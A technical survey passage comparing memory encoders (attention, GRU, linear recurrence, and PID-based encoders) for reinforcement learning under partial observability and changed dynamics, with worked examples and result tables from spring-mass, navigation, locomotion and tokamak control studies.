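Wang and Chen's encoder filters the history separately across observations and across time, applies attention to the result and averages it into a short vector. They report higher returns than recurrent encoders with the same number of weights on simulated control tasks. Those tasks hide a fixed set of state variables, such as velocities, so the missing information is usually available from a few recent readings. That favours a short window and does not test long memory. (An encoder based on the terms of a PID controller restricts the operations further, to fixed sums and differences.)

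### Attention

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, computes a weighted average of past inputs and chooses the weights by comparing them. Each past step $i$ supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, the current step supplies a query $q$, and

$$z = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights are positive and add up to one. Keys usually include a code for the position in the sequence, since the average would otherwise be the same in any order.

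If the query matches all four test readings equally, each gets a weight of a quarter and the average is 7.5 cm, which is 7.5 cm behind the current reading. The readings are on average 1.5 steps, or 0.15 seconds, old, so the estimated speed is 0.5 m/s. The position codes can also single out the previous reading. If its score is 5 and the others score 0, it gets 98 per cent of the weight and the average is 9.9 cm. That is 5.1 cm behind the current reading, and dividing by the 0.1-second step gives 0.51 m/s.

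If the mass coasts for 100 readings and the scores stay the same, the previous reading's weight falls to 60 per cent, because 99 small weights now share the total with it. Many of those weights belong to positions metres behind, so the estimate rises to 10.3 m/s, about twenty times the true speed. A trained network can learn sharper scores, but training on four readings does little to produce them.

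The usual protection is to limit the history to a fixed number of steps. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, use the last $k$ observations with learned position codes. They train the network to estimate action values at every step, including the early steps with little context. They reported faster and more stable learning than a recurrent network on most of their tasks. Like a window, their encoder cannot use observations older than $k$ steps, but within that limit it can pick out a single old observation without carrying it through every update in between.

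### What a longer history costs

| Encoder | Work for one new step | What it stores | Processing a recorded episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of $k$ steps | grows with $k$ | the last $k$ steps | all steps at once |
| GRU | constant | the memory vector | one step after another |
| Linear recurrence | constant | the memory vector | merged in pairs |
| Convolution | grows with its number of layers | the steps within its reach | all steps at once |
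| Attention over the whole history | grows with the history | every past step | all steps at once |

Attention over a whole episode of $n$ steps takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons, which is 12,880 for 160 steps and 512 million for 32,000. Linear recurrence saves a great deal of computation for language models, which work at the larger scale. These savings matter less for most control policies, which work nearer the smaller scale.

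### How much of the belief a recurrent memory holds

A GRU trained on reward alone receives no instruction to track hidden states. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured whether it does so anyway. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate Q-values in tasks with known models, computed or approximated the correct belief $b$ for each history, and estimated its mutual information with the memory:

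$$I(z;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,b)}{p(z)\,p(b)}\right].$$

This is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated.

One task was the corridor with a sign at the start, here 50 steps long. Without randomness, the correct belief always identifies one of 102 states, so the memory can share at most $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits of information with it. The best policies reached about 6.5 bits. No network whose memory shared fewer than 5 bits with the belief reached the maximum return, and the correlation between shared information and return across networks and stages of training was 0.82. In the other four tasks, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. Some correlation is expected because information and return both rise during training.

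Lambrechts and colleagues then added randomly drifting variables that did not affect the reward. The encoder's information about these variables generally fell during training, while its information about the relevant ones rose. This is efficient, but it means an encoder will tend to discard a system parameter that does not affect the reward in training, even if that parameter matters after the environment changes.

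The last test, which is the closest to history shift, kept the training unchanged and measured a GRU's memory on histories in which a growing share of the actions, up to all of them, was random. The memory's information about the belief still increased over training in every case, but there was less of it when the policy was noisier. Part of that decline may occur simply because an agent that wanders near the start visits fewer states, so there is less to know. The networks had also trained with 20 per cent random actions, which gave them more varied histories than expert demonstrations would. The result is somewhat reassuring about history shift, but the dynamics never changed, so it doesn't show how the memory would handle environment shift.

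### Why a linear memory can be enough

Bayes' rule multiplies and normalises probabilities, and a linear recurrence can do neither. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, resolve part of this puzzle by taking logarithms. Leave out the normalisation, and let $w_t(s)$ be the logarithm of the weight on state $s$. The update becomes

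$$w_t(s') = \log \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{w_{t-1}(s)} + \log O(s',a,o_t).$$

The first term is not linear in general, but it is linear if each action moves every state to exactly one next state and never moves two states to the same one. The sum then has a single term, so the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the update only rearranges the old numbers and adds new ones to them. A linear recurrence can do this exactly, with one memory entry per hidden state.

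For example, suppose a system alternates between two states and a sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. Each step swaps the two entries, then adds $\log 0.9$ to the entry that matches the reading and $\log 0.1$ to the other. After three readings that fit the alternation, the odds are $9^3 = 729$ to 1.

Real systems sometimes slip. If the transitions follow such a pattern except for a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues use

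$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,P_a\,w_{t-1} + \delta \log O(\cdot, o_t),$$

where $P_a$ does the rearranging for action $a$ and $\delta$ sets how fast old evidence fades. A small $\delta$ averages out more sensor noise but takes longer to notice a slip. With a suitable choice, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as for exact Bayesian inference. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts this expression by a factor of 6.7.

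The guarantee requires finitely many states, actions and observations. For the approximate version with actions, every observation must also be possible in every state, and no two states may have the same observation probabilities. A position sensor violates the second condition because it gives the same readings for an object moving left and one moving right at the same place. The exact version doesn't need that condition. It also allows a constant hidden mass, which the filter-stability conditions excluded, as long as the states include every possible mass. If the mass is 40 kg and the states don't include that value, $P_a$ describes the wrong motion and the guarantee no longer applies.

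Training may not find a suitable linear memory even when one exists. In a small game with 12 positions on a ring and four noisy beacons, a filter built from knowledge of the environment gave higher returns than a learned state-space layer called S5. The S5 layer needed 256 memory entries to match a learned version of the filter with 12, and both gave lower returns than the hand-built filter. The filter's exact log-weights made training slow and unstable because they kept falling, and converting them to probabilities gave the best returns. So even an exact summary of the history can be a poor input if its values keep drifting outside their usual range.

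### The recurrent baseline

Around 2020, many papers reported that plain recurrent policies did badly and proposed specialised methods for each type of hidden information. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) showed that much of the weakness came from poor implementation. Its tuned recurrent agent was at least comparable to the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. The paper reports the variant of the agent that worked best across each benchmark's tasks, which gives the agent some advantage.

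It was important to give the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent encoders. With a shared encoder, the agent failed to learn either of two simple tasks, probably because errors in the value estimate dominated training. The learning algorithm could matter far more than the type of memory. In the cases where each change helped most, switching the algorithm from TD3 to SAC raised a four-legged robot's return from 311 to 2,124, while replacing an LSTM (an older gated network with a separate memory cell) with a GRU raised a walking robot's worst-case return from 766 to 931. On average, the LSTM and GRU performed about the same.

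The agent also did well on the extrapolation test of Packer and colleagues, where earlier recurrent agents had failed. On the hopping robot, it matched the best earlier method within the training range and beat it outside. Shortening the context from 64 steps to 5 raised the success rate outside the range from 0.292 to 0.415. But in a task where a robot had to infer its target speed, lengthening the context from 64 to 400 steps helped. Ni and colleagues selected these examples because they showed the largest effects, so they show that a shorter or a longer context can help, but not how large the effect typically is.

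A plain window was still fairly competitive. In *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), a three-step window scored lower than a recurrent baseline on all five tasks, which used three simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities. On the task with the smallest gap, the window scored 974 and the baseline 1,048, a difference about the size of the reported spread. On the task with the largest gap, the scores were 1,654 and 2,133.

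### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) contains the comparison most relevant to changed environments. Its agents learn from recorded exploration without rewards and receive a task only at test time. They were trained on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tested with normal and doubled values. Three robots with two test conditions each give six settings.

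Stacking the last four observations and actions did worse than having no memory in five of the six settings. A GRU with a 32-step context did as well as or better than every other practical method in all six. So access to history can hurt or help under the same shift, depending on the encoder. The reason is unclear, because the two encoders differed in context length as well as type. In two of the three settings inside the training range, the agent without memory already matched one trained directly on the test dynamics, so an encoder could add little.

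Jeen and colleagues also replaced the GRU with a transformer and with a version of S4. Both did worse than the GRU on a walking robot whose observations sometimes dropped out, and training collapsed when they were used in both halves of the model. The robot's mass stayed the same in this comparison, so it measures how well the encoders learn, not how well they transfer.

Other recent results depend on the kind of memory the task requires. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), an LSTM scored best on a set of five Atari games with histories of 160 steps. A transformer and Mamba scored slightly lower and took longer to run, though further tuning might have changed the order. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) used a task that favours attention. The agent sees a colour, spends 750 steps collecting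 apples, and must then recall the colour. A transformer with access to all 780 steps beat DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model. A hybrid of the two, whose attention covered only 64 steps, closed most of the gap, even though the colour had left that window long before the agent had to recall it.

A GRU or LSTM is a sensible first choice for histories of up to a few hundred steps, and attention is worth trying when the policy must recall a specific old observation. None of these comparisons varies only the encoder type and then tests the policies under changed dynamics, so we can't use them to rank encoders by robustness.

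### Training the encoder to predict

Reward is a weak teacher for an encoder, since it may arrive rarely and depends on many actions at once. The next observation arrives at every step. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the corresponding model as

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the next observation given the history and the current action. The action is essential for transfer. A model that predicts without it can partly rely on what the policy usually does, and will then be wrong when the policy changes.

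Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, trained the encoder on prediction alone. Their method alternates between two phases. In the first phase, the encoder and a second network learn to predict several future observations from the history and a sequence of planned actions. In the second, the policy learns from $z$ while the encoder stays fixed, so noisy reward signals cannot change the encoder.

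In one test, an agent searches a grid for a target it cannot see, using a noisy signal of whether its last move brought it closer. Encoders with lower prediction error tended to produce policies with higher returns, for both GRUs and transformers. The method reached about the same return as end-to-end training, and reached it sooner. In other tasks, the policy could fail to learn even when the predictions were accurate.

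These results concern return in the training environment. If the mass is always 20 kg, training on prediction cannot distinguish differencing from the force sum any better than training on reward can, because both methods give the right velocity and so the right next position. If the mass varies between episodes, identifying it improves prediction, even when it doesn't improve reward. An encoder trained on prediction could therefore help with a later task that depends on the mass. But prediction also fills the encoder's memory with whatever else is predictable, including the clouds and timers in a video game.

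How far ahead the encoder predicts matters a lot. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second. From rest, a push of 10 newtons moves a 20 kg mass by 2.5 mm in one step and a 40 kg mass by 1.25 mm. A sensor with 1 cm of noise would hide that difference. After a full second, the distances are 25 cm and 12.5 cm, so the mass is much harder to ignore when the encoder predicts ten steps ahead.

*Zero-WAM* (2026) uses a similar idea for robots that receive a new task as a video of a person doing it. The robot's recent history is usually enough to predict what comes next, so the model learns to neglect the video and then lacks the information it needs on an unfamiliar task. To prevent this, *Zero-WAM* trains the model to predict several segments of future robot video, spaced further apart. These predictions must pass through the representation the policy uses. Otherwise, a separate branch could learn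 from the human video by itself, and the policy would gain nothing once that branch was removed.

Whatever the encoder has learned, prediction is still useful after a shift because a controller can compare predicted and actual readings without knowing the reward. If it predicts that the coasting mass will move 5 cm per step and measures 2.5 cm, it has evidence, before the task visibly fails, that the force sum is wrong.

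## An encoder limited to sums and differences: what it gains and loses

Most general-purpose encoders can learn the force sum that fails at 40 kg. A designer can prevent this by fixing in advance what the encoder computes. In 2023, Char and Schneider tried this with the operations of the PID controller, a design more than a century old that engineers still use widely, including on tokamaks. PID controllers combine past readings only by adding and subtracting them, and Char and Schneider argued that many control tasks need nothing more from the history.

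### What a PID controller computes

A PID controller makes a measured signal follow a target. With $e_t$ for the error (the target minus the reading) and $\Delta$ for the time step, its action is

$$a_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i\,\Delta + K_D\,\frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta}.$$

The three constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are the gains, which an engineer or a search algorithm has to tune. (Char and Schneider subtract the target from the reading instead, which only reverses the signs of the gains.)

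Suppose a mass approaches its target and the controller takes four readings, 0.1 seconds apart.

| Reading | Error (cm) | Integral (cm·s) | Derivative (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 | −40 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | −30 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0 | −20 |

With gains of 50, 20 and 30 in SI units, the force at the fourth reading is $0.5 + 0.4 - 6 = -5.1$ newtons. The controller is already braking 1 cm short of the target because the derivative shows that the mass is approaching fast.

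The integral term lets the controller adapt to an unknown force, such as the pull of a spring, without estimating the spring's stiffness. Holding a mass 0.5 m from the rest position of a spring of stiffness 2 takes a constant 1 newton. A controller with only the first term, which is 8 times the error, produces no force at zero error, so the mass settles at 0.4 m, where the two forces balance. With a stiffness of 6, it settles at 0.29 m. An integral term keeps changing while any error remains, so if the loop is stable, it settles at the force needed to hold the mass at 0.5 m, which is 1 newton for the first spring and 3 for the second.

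None of the three terms uses the mass or the past forces, so they cannot encode a memorised mass of 20 kg. The gains can still be wrong for a new mass, because a given braking force slows a 100 kg mass only a fifth as quickly as a 20 kg one.

### From a controller to an encoder

The simpler of the two encoders, which Char and Schneider call PIDE, passes the three terms to a neural network that replaces the weighted sum. A task with $M$ signals gives $3M$ numbers, so two masses give six. The network can combine these numbers freely, so it can, for example, push one mass in response to the other's error. However, PIDE needs a target for every signal, which a task like walking doesn't provide.

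The generalised version, GPIDE, works without targets. It has several "heads", each of which summarises the history in its own way:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_i^h &= f^h(o_{i-1},\, a_{i-1},\, r_{i-1},\, o_i - o_{i-1}), \\
w_t^h &= \ell^h(v_1^h, \ldots, v_t^h), \\
z_t &= g(w_t^1, \ldots, w_t^H).
\end{aligned}
$$

First, a learned linear map $f^h$ turns each step into a vector. Its inputs include the difference between successive observations, so the network does not have to learn to compute it. Then $\ell^h$ combines the vectors from all steps into one, and a small learned network $g$ merges the outputs of the $H$ heads.

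The encoder can combine the steps in three ways. A summation head adds the vectors. An attention head averages them with learned weights. An exponential smoothing head starts from the first vector and then keeps the running average that Eberhard and colleagues later analysed, in which the newest step has weight $\alpha = 1-\lambda$. For the errors 10, 6, 3 and 1, summation gives 20. Smoothing gives 5.9 with $\alpha = 0.25$, 3.25 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the latest error, 1, with $\alpha = 1$. An average always stays within the range of its inputs, so only a summation head can build up an integral.

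Three heads are enough to reproduce a PID controller's terms exactly. One smooths the error with $\alpha = 1$, one sums the error, and one smooths the change in error with $\alpha = 1$. But the generalised encoder's added flexibility also lets it learn to sum other quantities. If the observations or actions include the force, a summation head can recreate the fragile estimate by adding up forces and dividing by a memorised mass of 20 kg.

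Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write the PID controller as a linear recurrence with two memory entries, the running integral and the last error:

$$z_t = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} z_{t-1} + \begin{bmatrix} \Delta \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} e_t .$$

They call this a classical fact. They also prove that no LSTM of any width can reproduce the integral forever, because an LSTM's output is bounded while the integral of a constant error grows without limit. The same argument applies to a GRU. This limitation matters less in an episode of 100 steps, where the integral is also bounded and a GRU can approximate it.

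### How the study compared the encoders

For the tracking tasks, Char and Schneider trained every encoder with the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC for one million steps. They tested each policy on the same 100 settings, each specifying the targets and system parameters, and used a separate 100 for development. The reported returns are averages over five training runs. The generalised encoder had six heads (one summation, two attention, three smoothing) and 13,228 parameters on tasks with one signal, close to the GRU's 14,240. The transformer had 25,542. These three encoders each produced a summary of 64 numbers, while the PID encoder produced three or six. As a reference, Char and Schneider used an ordinary PID controller with gains found by automated search.

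The generalised encoder and the transformer received the differences between observations as inputs, while the GRU received only the observations and had to learn to compute the differences. Some of the GRU's disadvantage may therefore come from its inputs rather than from the way it combines steps. The researchers also lacked the computing resources to tune every method fully.

The study's main tables scale scores so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100. In the easiest task, these scores correspond to returns of −6.14 and −5.69. The figures below are raw returns from the study's appendix. In the spring tasks, the reward at each step is the negative distance from the target, so returns closer to zero are better.

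### One mass, then two

The single-mass task came in three versions. The fixed version always used a 20 kg mass. With small variation, each episode drew the mass from 17.5 to 40 kg, and with large variation, from 10 to 100 kg. The spring constant and damping also varied, up to 6 and 10 respectively with large variation. The transfer gaps below are measured against the policy trained and tested on large variation.

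| Encoder | Fixed, tested on fixed | Fixed, tested on large | Small, tested on large | Large, tested on large | Gap from fixed | Gap from small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | −5.76 | −12.52 | −9.82 | −9.44 | 3.08 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | −5.75 | −10.87 | −10.01 | −9.67 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| PID encoder | −5.69 | −11.44 | −10.88 | −10.37 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| Generalised encoder | −5.76 | −11.61 | −10.43 | −9.66 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
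| PID controller | −6.14 | −11.39 | −11.18 | −11.12 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The four learned policies performed almost equally well on the one mass they were trained on. Under large variation the GRU did worst, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to 20 kg. But the transformer, the largest encoder, had the best transferred return. The PID encoder's gap was slightly smaller than the transformer's only because retraining helped it less, and the PID controller's gap was tiny because retraining hardly helped it at all.

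The GRU's weakness also disappeared once the training parameters varied. Training with small variation moved it from last place to first when tested on large variation. It also did best when training and testing both used small variation, or both used large variation. With large variation in training, its return was 0.93 higher than the PID encoder's, probably because it could infer the properties of the mass and spring. Restricting the encoder therefore hurt performance on this simple system when training was varied.

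In the second task, three springs and three dampers connect two masses to each other and to a wall on either side. The system has eight parameters, and a separate force acts on each mass.

| Encoder | Fixed, tested on fixed | Fixed, tested on large | Small, tested on large | Large, tested on large | Gap from fixed | Gap from small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | −16.20 | −37.21 | −31.27 | −29.34 | 7.87 | 1.93 |
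| Transformer | −15.41 | −28.16 | −26.04 | −24.43 | 3.73 | 1.61 |
| PID encoder | −12.64 | −25.29 | −23.82 | −24.06 | 1.23 | −0.24 |
| Generalised encoder | −13.49 | −27.54 | −23.65 | −22.08 | 5.46 | 1.57 |
| PID controllers | −15.33 | −27.59 | −26.57 | −25.29 | 2.30 | 1.28 |

Here both new encoders had better returns than the GRU and the transformer in all four combinations of training and test. The PID encoder was best when the parameters were fixed in training, and the generalised encoder was best when they varied widely. The PID encoder's gap is negative because it did slightly better when transferred from small variation than after training on large variation.

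The GRU did worse than two separate PID controllers in every column, including the first, where nothing changed between training and test. Overfitting to the training parameters cannot explain that first result, so a large part of the GRU's deficit on this task must come from failing to learn the task well, perhaps because it had to learn to compute differences. The generalised encoder's advantage under large variation also came mostly from its flexibility. After training on fixed parameters, its transfer gap was larger than the transformer's, and its return was about equal to that of the PID controllers.

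### Friction that the simulator left out

The navigation task separates overfitting from poor learning more clearly. An agent pushes itself across a surface to a target, with a small penalty for using force. In training there is no friction and the agent's mass is between 15 and 25. The test adds friction that varies between episodes and widens the mass range to between 5 and 35.

Without friction, the four learned encoders had almost the same return, between −13.7 and −13.8. With friction, the GRU's return fell to −29.9, the transformer's to −22.8, the generalised encoder's to −21.2 and the PID encoder's to −20.4. The PID controller's return fell from −17.2 to −23.9, so with friction it beat only the GRU. After training with friction, all four encoders had returns between −16.0 and −16.6. The transfer gaps were therefore 13.49 for the GRU, 6.75 for the transformer, 5.25 for the generalised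 encoder and 3.82 for the PID encoder.

The policies were nearly tied in training and again after retraining, so neither poor learning nor a lack of capacity can explain differences of this size. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of encoder affects robustness. It also fits the force-sum example. Friction lowers the speed that a given push produces, so an encoder that infers speed from past forces will overestimate it, while differencing still gives the right speed. But Char and Schneider did not examine what the encoders had computed. They suspected that the GRU's step-by-step updating makes it prone to overfitting, but the lack of differences in its input is another possible cause.

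In a run with five times the training, the policy with the simplest encoder, PID, was robust from the start but became less so as training continued. The encoder's three terms do not change during training, so the policy network must have adapted to the absence of friction.

### Where plain PID transferred best

The ranking on the tokamak tasks was almost the opposite. One task was to hold $\beta_N$, a normalised ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, at a target by changing the power of the beams that heat the plasma. The other was to control both $\beta_N$ and the plasma's rotation by changing power and torque.

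The policies were trained in a simple simulator built from physical equations. It kept properties such as the plasma's shape fixed within an episode and left out events in which the plasma escapes confinement. The test environment, labeled "real" in the study, was a second simulator, a set of neural networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. No policy from the study ran on DIII-D itself.

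| Method | $\beta_N$: simple simulator | $\beta_N$: transferred | $\beta_N$: retrained | Both: simple simulator | Both: transferred | Both: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | −7.19 | −31.21 | −13.62 | −18.53 | −45.91 | −24.81 |
| Transformer | −7.22 | −31.49 | −13.47 | −18.79 | −48.23 | −25.54 |
| PID encoder | −8.71 | −43.78 | −13.08 | −21.36 | −60.23 | −24.86 |
| Generalised encoder | −7.21 | −26.83 | −13.30 | −18.45 | −41.86 | −24.21 |
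| PID controller | −8.09 | −16.41 | −13.56 | −27.56 | −30.08 | −27.09 |

The generalised encoder transferred better than the GRU and the transformer, but far worse than the PID controller. On the first task, the controller's transfer gap was 2.85 and the generalised encoder's was 13.53. The PID encoder had the largest gaps on both tasks, at 30.70 and 35.37.

The PID encoder outputs the same terms that the PID controller uses, so its failure cannot be due to missing information. After retraining in the data-driven simulator, it gave the best return of all on the $\beta_N$ task. In the terminology of Hüyük and colleagues, its loss is therefore decision regret. The three terms were adequate, but the network that turned them into actions had learned a rule that did not transfer. The rule was not good even in the simple simulator, where the PID controller beat it on the $\beta_N$ task. Char and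 Schneider found this curious and did not explain it.

The restriction on the whole policy probably protected the PID controller. The policy is a weighted sum with three gains per signal, so it can do little to exploit quirks of the simulator. The same restriction lowers performance when the simulator is accurate. On the task with two targets, the controller's return was −27.1 after retraining in the data-driven simulator, against −24.2 for the generalised encoder. The controller would still be the better choice with a simulator as crude as the simple one.

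### Walking robots

The locomotion tasks have no targets, so the PID encoder does not apply. The tasks use four simulated robots (half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant), each in two versions, one that hides the velocities and one that hides the positions. Each policy is trained and tested on the same dynamics, so the results measure flexibility but not transfer.

Char and Schneider report that the generalised encoder did 1.7 times as well as the previous best method, a GRU trained with the algorithm TD3. That ratio compares average scores of 63.2 and 36.5, on a scale where a policy without memory gets 0 and a policy that sees both positions and velocities gets 100. The average raw returns were 1,886 and 1,353, a ratio of 1.4. Neither ratio measures the effect of the encoder alone, because the generalised encoder was trained with SAC instead of TD3, and Ni and colleagues had found that the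 learning algorithm can matter more than the type of memory. Two other policies trained with SAC are closer comparisons, with average raw returns of 1,234 for one with an LSTM and 693 for one with a transformer.

The generalised encoder had the highest average return on six of the eight tasks. On the half-cheetah with hidden positions, its return was only 1,023, compared with 1,980 for the GRU, because some training runs were unstable. Without attention heads, it reached about 1,800.

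Hidden positions are generally harder to recover than hidden velocities, as *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* points out. Adding up velocities gives only the distance travelled, not the starting position. The generalised encoder's scores reflect this, averaging 85 when velocities were hidden and 42 when positions were.

### Which heads help, and how much history

To find out which heads mattered, Char and Schneider repeated the experiments with three other sets of six heads. One set had only smoothing heads, one replaced a smoothing head with a summation head, and one had only attention heads. The first four rows below give returns after transfer, and the last gives the average return on the locomotion tasks.

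| Task | Original mix | Smoothing only | Smoothing and one sum | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mass, fixed to large | −11.61 | −11.48 | −12.50 | −11.52 |
| Two masses, fixed to large | −27.54 | −31.14 | −28.14 | −31.84 |
| Navigation, friction added | −21.23 | −21.09 | −21.64 | −22.57 |
| $\beta_N$, transferred | −26.83 | −24.88 | −23.63 | −32.83 |
| Locomotion | 1,886 | 1,966 | 2,034 | 1,314 |

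Attention alone did worst in every row except the first. On the half-cheetah, its learned weights looked like a rough copy of exponential smoothing, so the policy had spent training effort on something that a fixed formula does better. Removing attention from the original mix improved both the $\beta_N$ transfer and the locomotion results. (The sets without attention also used a wider range of $\alpha$, so the gain may not come entirely from dropping attention.)

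Whether summation helps depends on the task. With two masses, replacing one smoothing head with a summation head recovered 3 points of return after transfer. With one mass, the same change lost about 1 point and left the policy no better than the GRU. A sum has no upper limit and does not discount old inputs, so a system with unfamiliar parameters can drive it to values that did not occur in training.

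Char and Schneider also varied the context length on the locomotion tasks. Increasing it from 4 steps to 16 improved the results greatly, and increasing it to 64 usually helped further. Going from 64 to 128 helped on some tasks, such as the half-cheetah with hidden velocities, and slightly hurt on others. The encoder with attention heads sometimes did worse even between 16 and 64 steps, while the one without them mostly kept improving up to 64. The environment stayed the same in all of these runs, so they do not measure how context length affects robustness.

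Only the simpler PID encoder clearly reduced training time. On the two-mass task, a run took about 4.5 hours with the PID encoder, 14.5 with the GRU, 17 with the generalised encoder and 21 with the transformer. The generalised encoder recomputed its sums and averages from scratch at every step. Storing the previous value would avoid this for every head except attention.

### Events that a sum or an average cannot keep apart

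Char and Schneider doubted that the generalised encoder suits tasks in which the agent must remember an event, such as picking up a key that opens a door later. A smoothing head with $\alpha = 0.25$, the slowest in the original mix, gives an event from 20 steps ago a weight of 0.0008. A summation head keeps the event at full weight but adds everything that happens afterwards to the same total, so the agent can't tell from the total when anything happened.

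This weakness comes from the chosen settings as much as from the method. For a corridor of 100 squares in Eberhard and colleagues' task, the recommended $\lambda$ is 0.99, which corresponds to a smoothing head with $\alpha = 0.01$. The versions without attention had either such a head or a summation head, but none of the tasks tested this kind of memory. The designer also has to know roughly how long the memory must last.

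The researchers also expected a more flexible encoder might do better in systems with more dimensions or more complex dynamics. They did not test images. Subtracting one camera image from another doesn't give a velocity the way subtracting joint angles does, so a second network would first have to turn each image into suitable numbers.

### Later tests of the idea

Later work supports the use of simple recurrences but has not tested the generalised encoder again under changed dynamics. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) used the same four robots from the locomotion benchmark, with either positions or velocities hidden. A linear recurrent unit and an LSTM both beat a GPT-style transformer on all eight tasks. This agrees with the poor results for attention in 2023, although the LSTM is no simpler than a GRU.

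A PID structure can also go into the part of the policy that chooses actions. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a neural network outputs the gains, and a PID layer computes the action from them. The network receives the current state and target and those of the two previous steps. Two past steps are enough if the controller computes changes in its action,

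$$a_t - a_{t-1} = K_P(e_t - e_{t-1}) + K_I\, e_t\,\Delta + K_D\,\frac{e_t - 2e_{t-1} + e_{t-2}}{\Delta},$$

because the previous action then carries the accumulated integral. The version with the PID layer used three layers of 16 units, while a policy without it needed three layers of 128.

If the policy is only a PID controller, training it also comes with mathematical guarantees. *Globally Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with PID Control Policies* (Sharma et al., 2025) proves that gradient methods converge to the best gains in the setting it analyses. The proof concerns the best PID controller for a given environment and does not show that its gains suit another.

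Félix-Arredondo and colleagues measured how much a learned memory can add to a well-tuned PID controller. They simulated three families of systems: a linear oscillator, an oscillator with a nonlinear spring, and a system whose input saturates. For each family, they searched for the best PID controller using at least 650 times as many simulated episodes as one learned policy was trained on. They then added the output of a recurrent network with eight units to the controller's action. The network's output started at zero, so the combined policy initially matched the tuned controller and could depart from it only where that improved performance in training.

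| Family | Tuned start, similar systems | Tuned start, shifted systems | Untuned start, similar systems | Untuned start, shifted systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear oscillator | −3.5% | −2.0% | −3.7% | −2.1% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | −3.5% | −2.3% | +14.0% | +17.5% |
| Saturating input | −1.9% | −2.6% | +3.0% | +2.6% |

The table gives the change in cost relative to the tuned PID controller, so negative numbers are improvements. The shifted systems had parameters just outside the training range, larger targets and noisier sensors. Starting from the tuned controller gave a small improvement that persisted on the shifted systems. The main aim of the study was to test whether a policy that started from untuned gains could beat the tuned controller by at least 5 per cent, and it did not in any family.

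So on systems like these, good gains capture most of the useful information in the error history, and a small network added on top of them is safer than one that must also find the gains. The experiment does not show how a GRU or an ordinary LSTM would have performed, because the researchers dropped those comparisons to save computation.

### Back to the tokamak

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga, Char, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a learned policy with no history encoder on the real DIII-D tokamak. The policy controlled the plasma's rotation profile, which gives the rotation at every distance from the centre and is therefore harder to control than a single number. It received the current profile and tracking error, the present and upcoming targets, and the actuator settings. The rotation followed changes in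 the target but stayed offset from it, more so than in simulation. An integral term corrects this kind of lasting offset, and the policy had none. The missing integral may not be the only cause, because the real-time measurements were also noisier than the reconstructed profiles used in training.

A follow-up study added both an integral and a memory. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, put a leaky integral of the error into the reward,

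$$I_t = 0.9\,I_{t-1} + e_t,$$

so that a constant error builds up to ten times its size and becomes expensive. They then compared several kinds of memory. All policies trained in a simulator made of recurrent networks. The researchers tested them in that simulator, with a different sampling method, and in a second one made of transformers.

| What the policy receives | Rotation, recurrent simulator | Rotation, transformer simulator | Temperature, recurrent simulator | Temperature, transformer simulator |
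|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | −383 | −372 | −184 | −265 |
| Last ten steps | −375 | −469 | −235 | −342 |
| GRU memory trained on reward | −362 | −441 | −169 | −308 |
| Current observation and time | −316 | −418 | −177 | −271 |
| Memory trained to predict the plasma | −299 | −345 | −149 | −250 |

The GRU trained on reward did slightly better than the memoryless policy in the familiar simulator and clearly worse in the unfamiliar one. The navigation task showed the same pattern in a different system and with a different learning algorithm. Elapsed time acted much like the frame counter in Pong. It improved rotation control in the simulator that supplied the training data and worsened it in the other.

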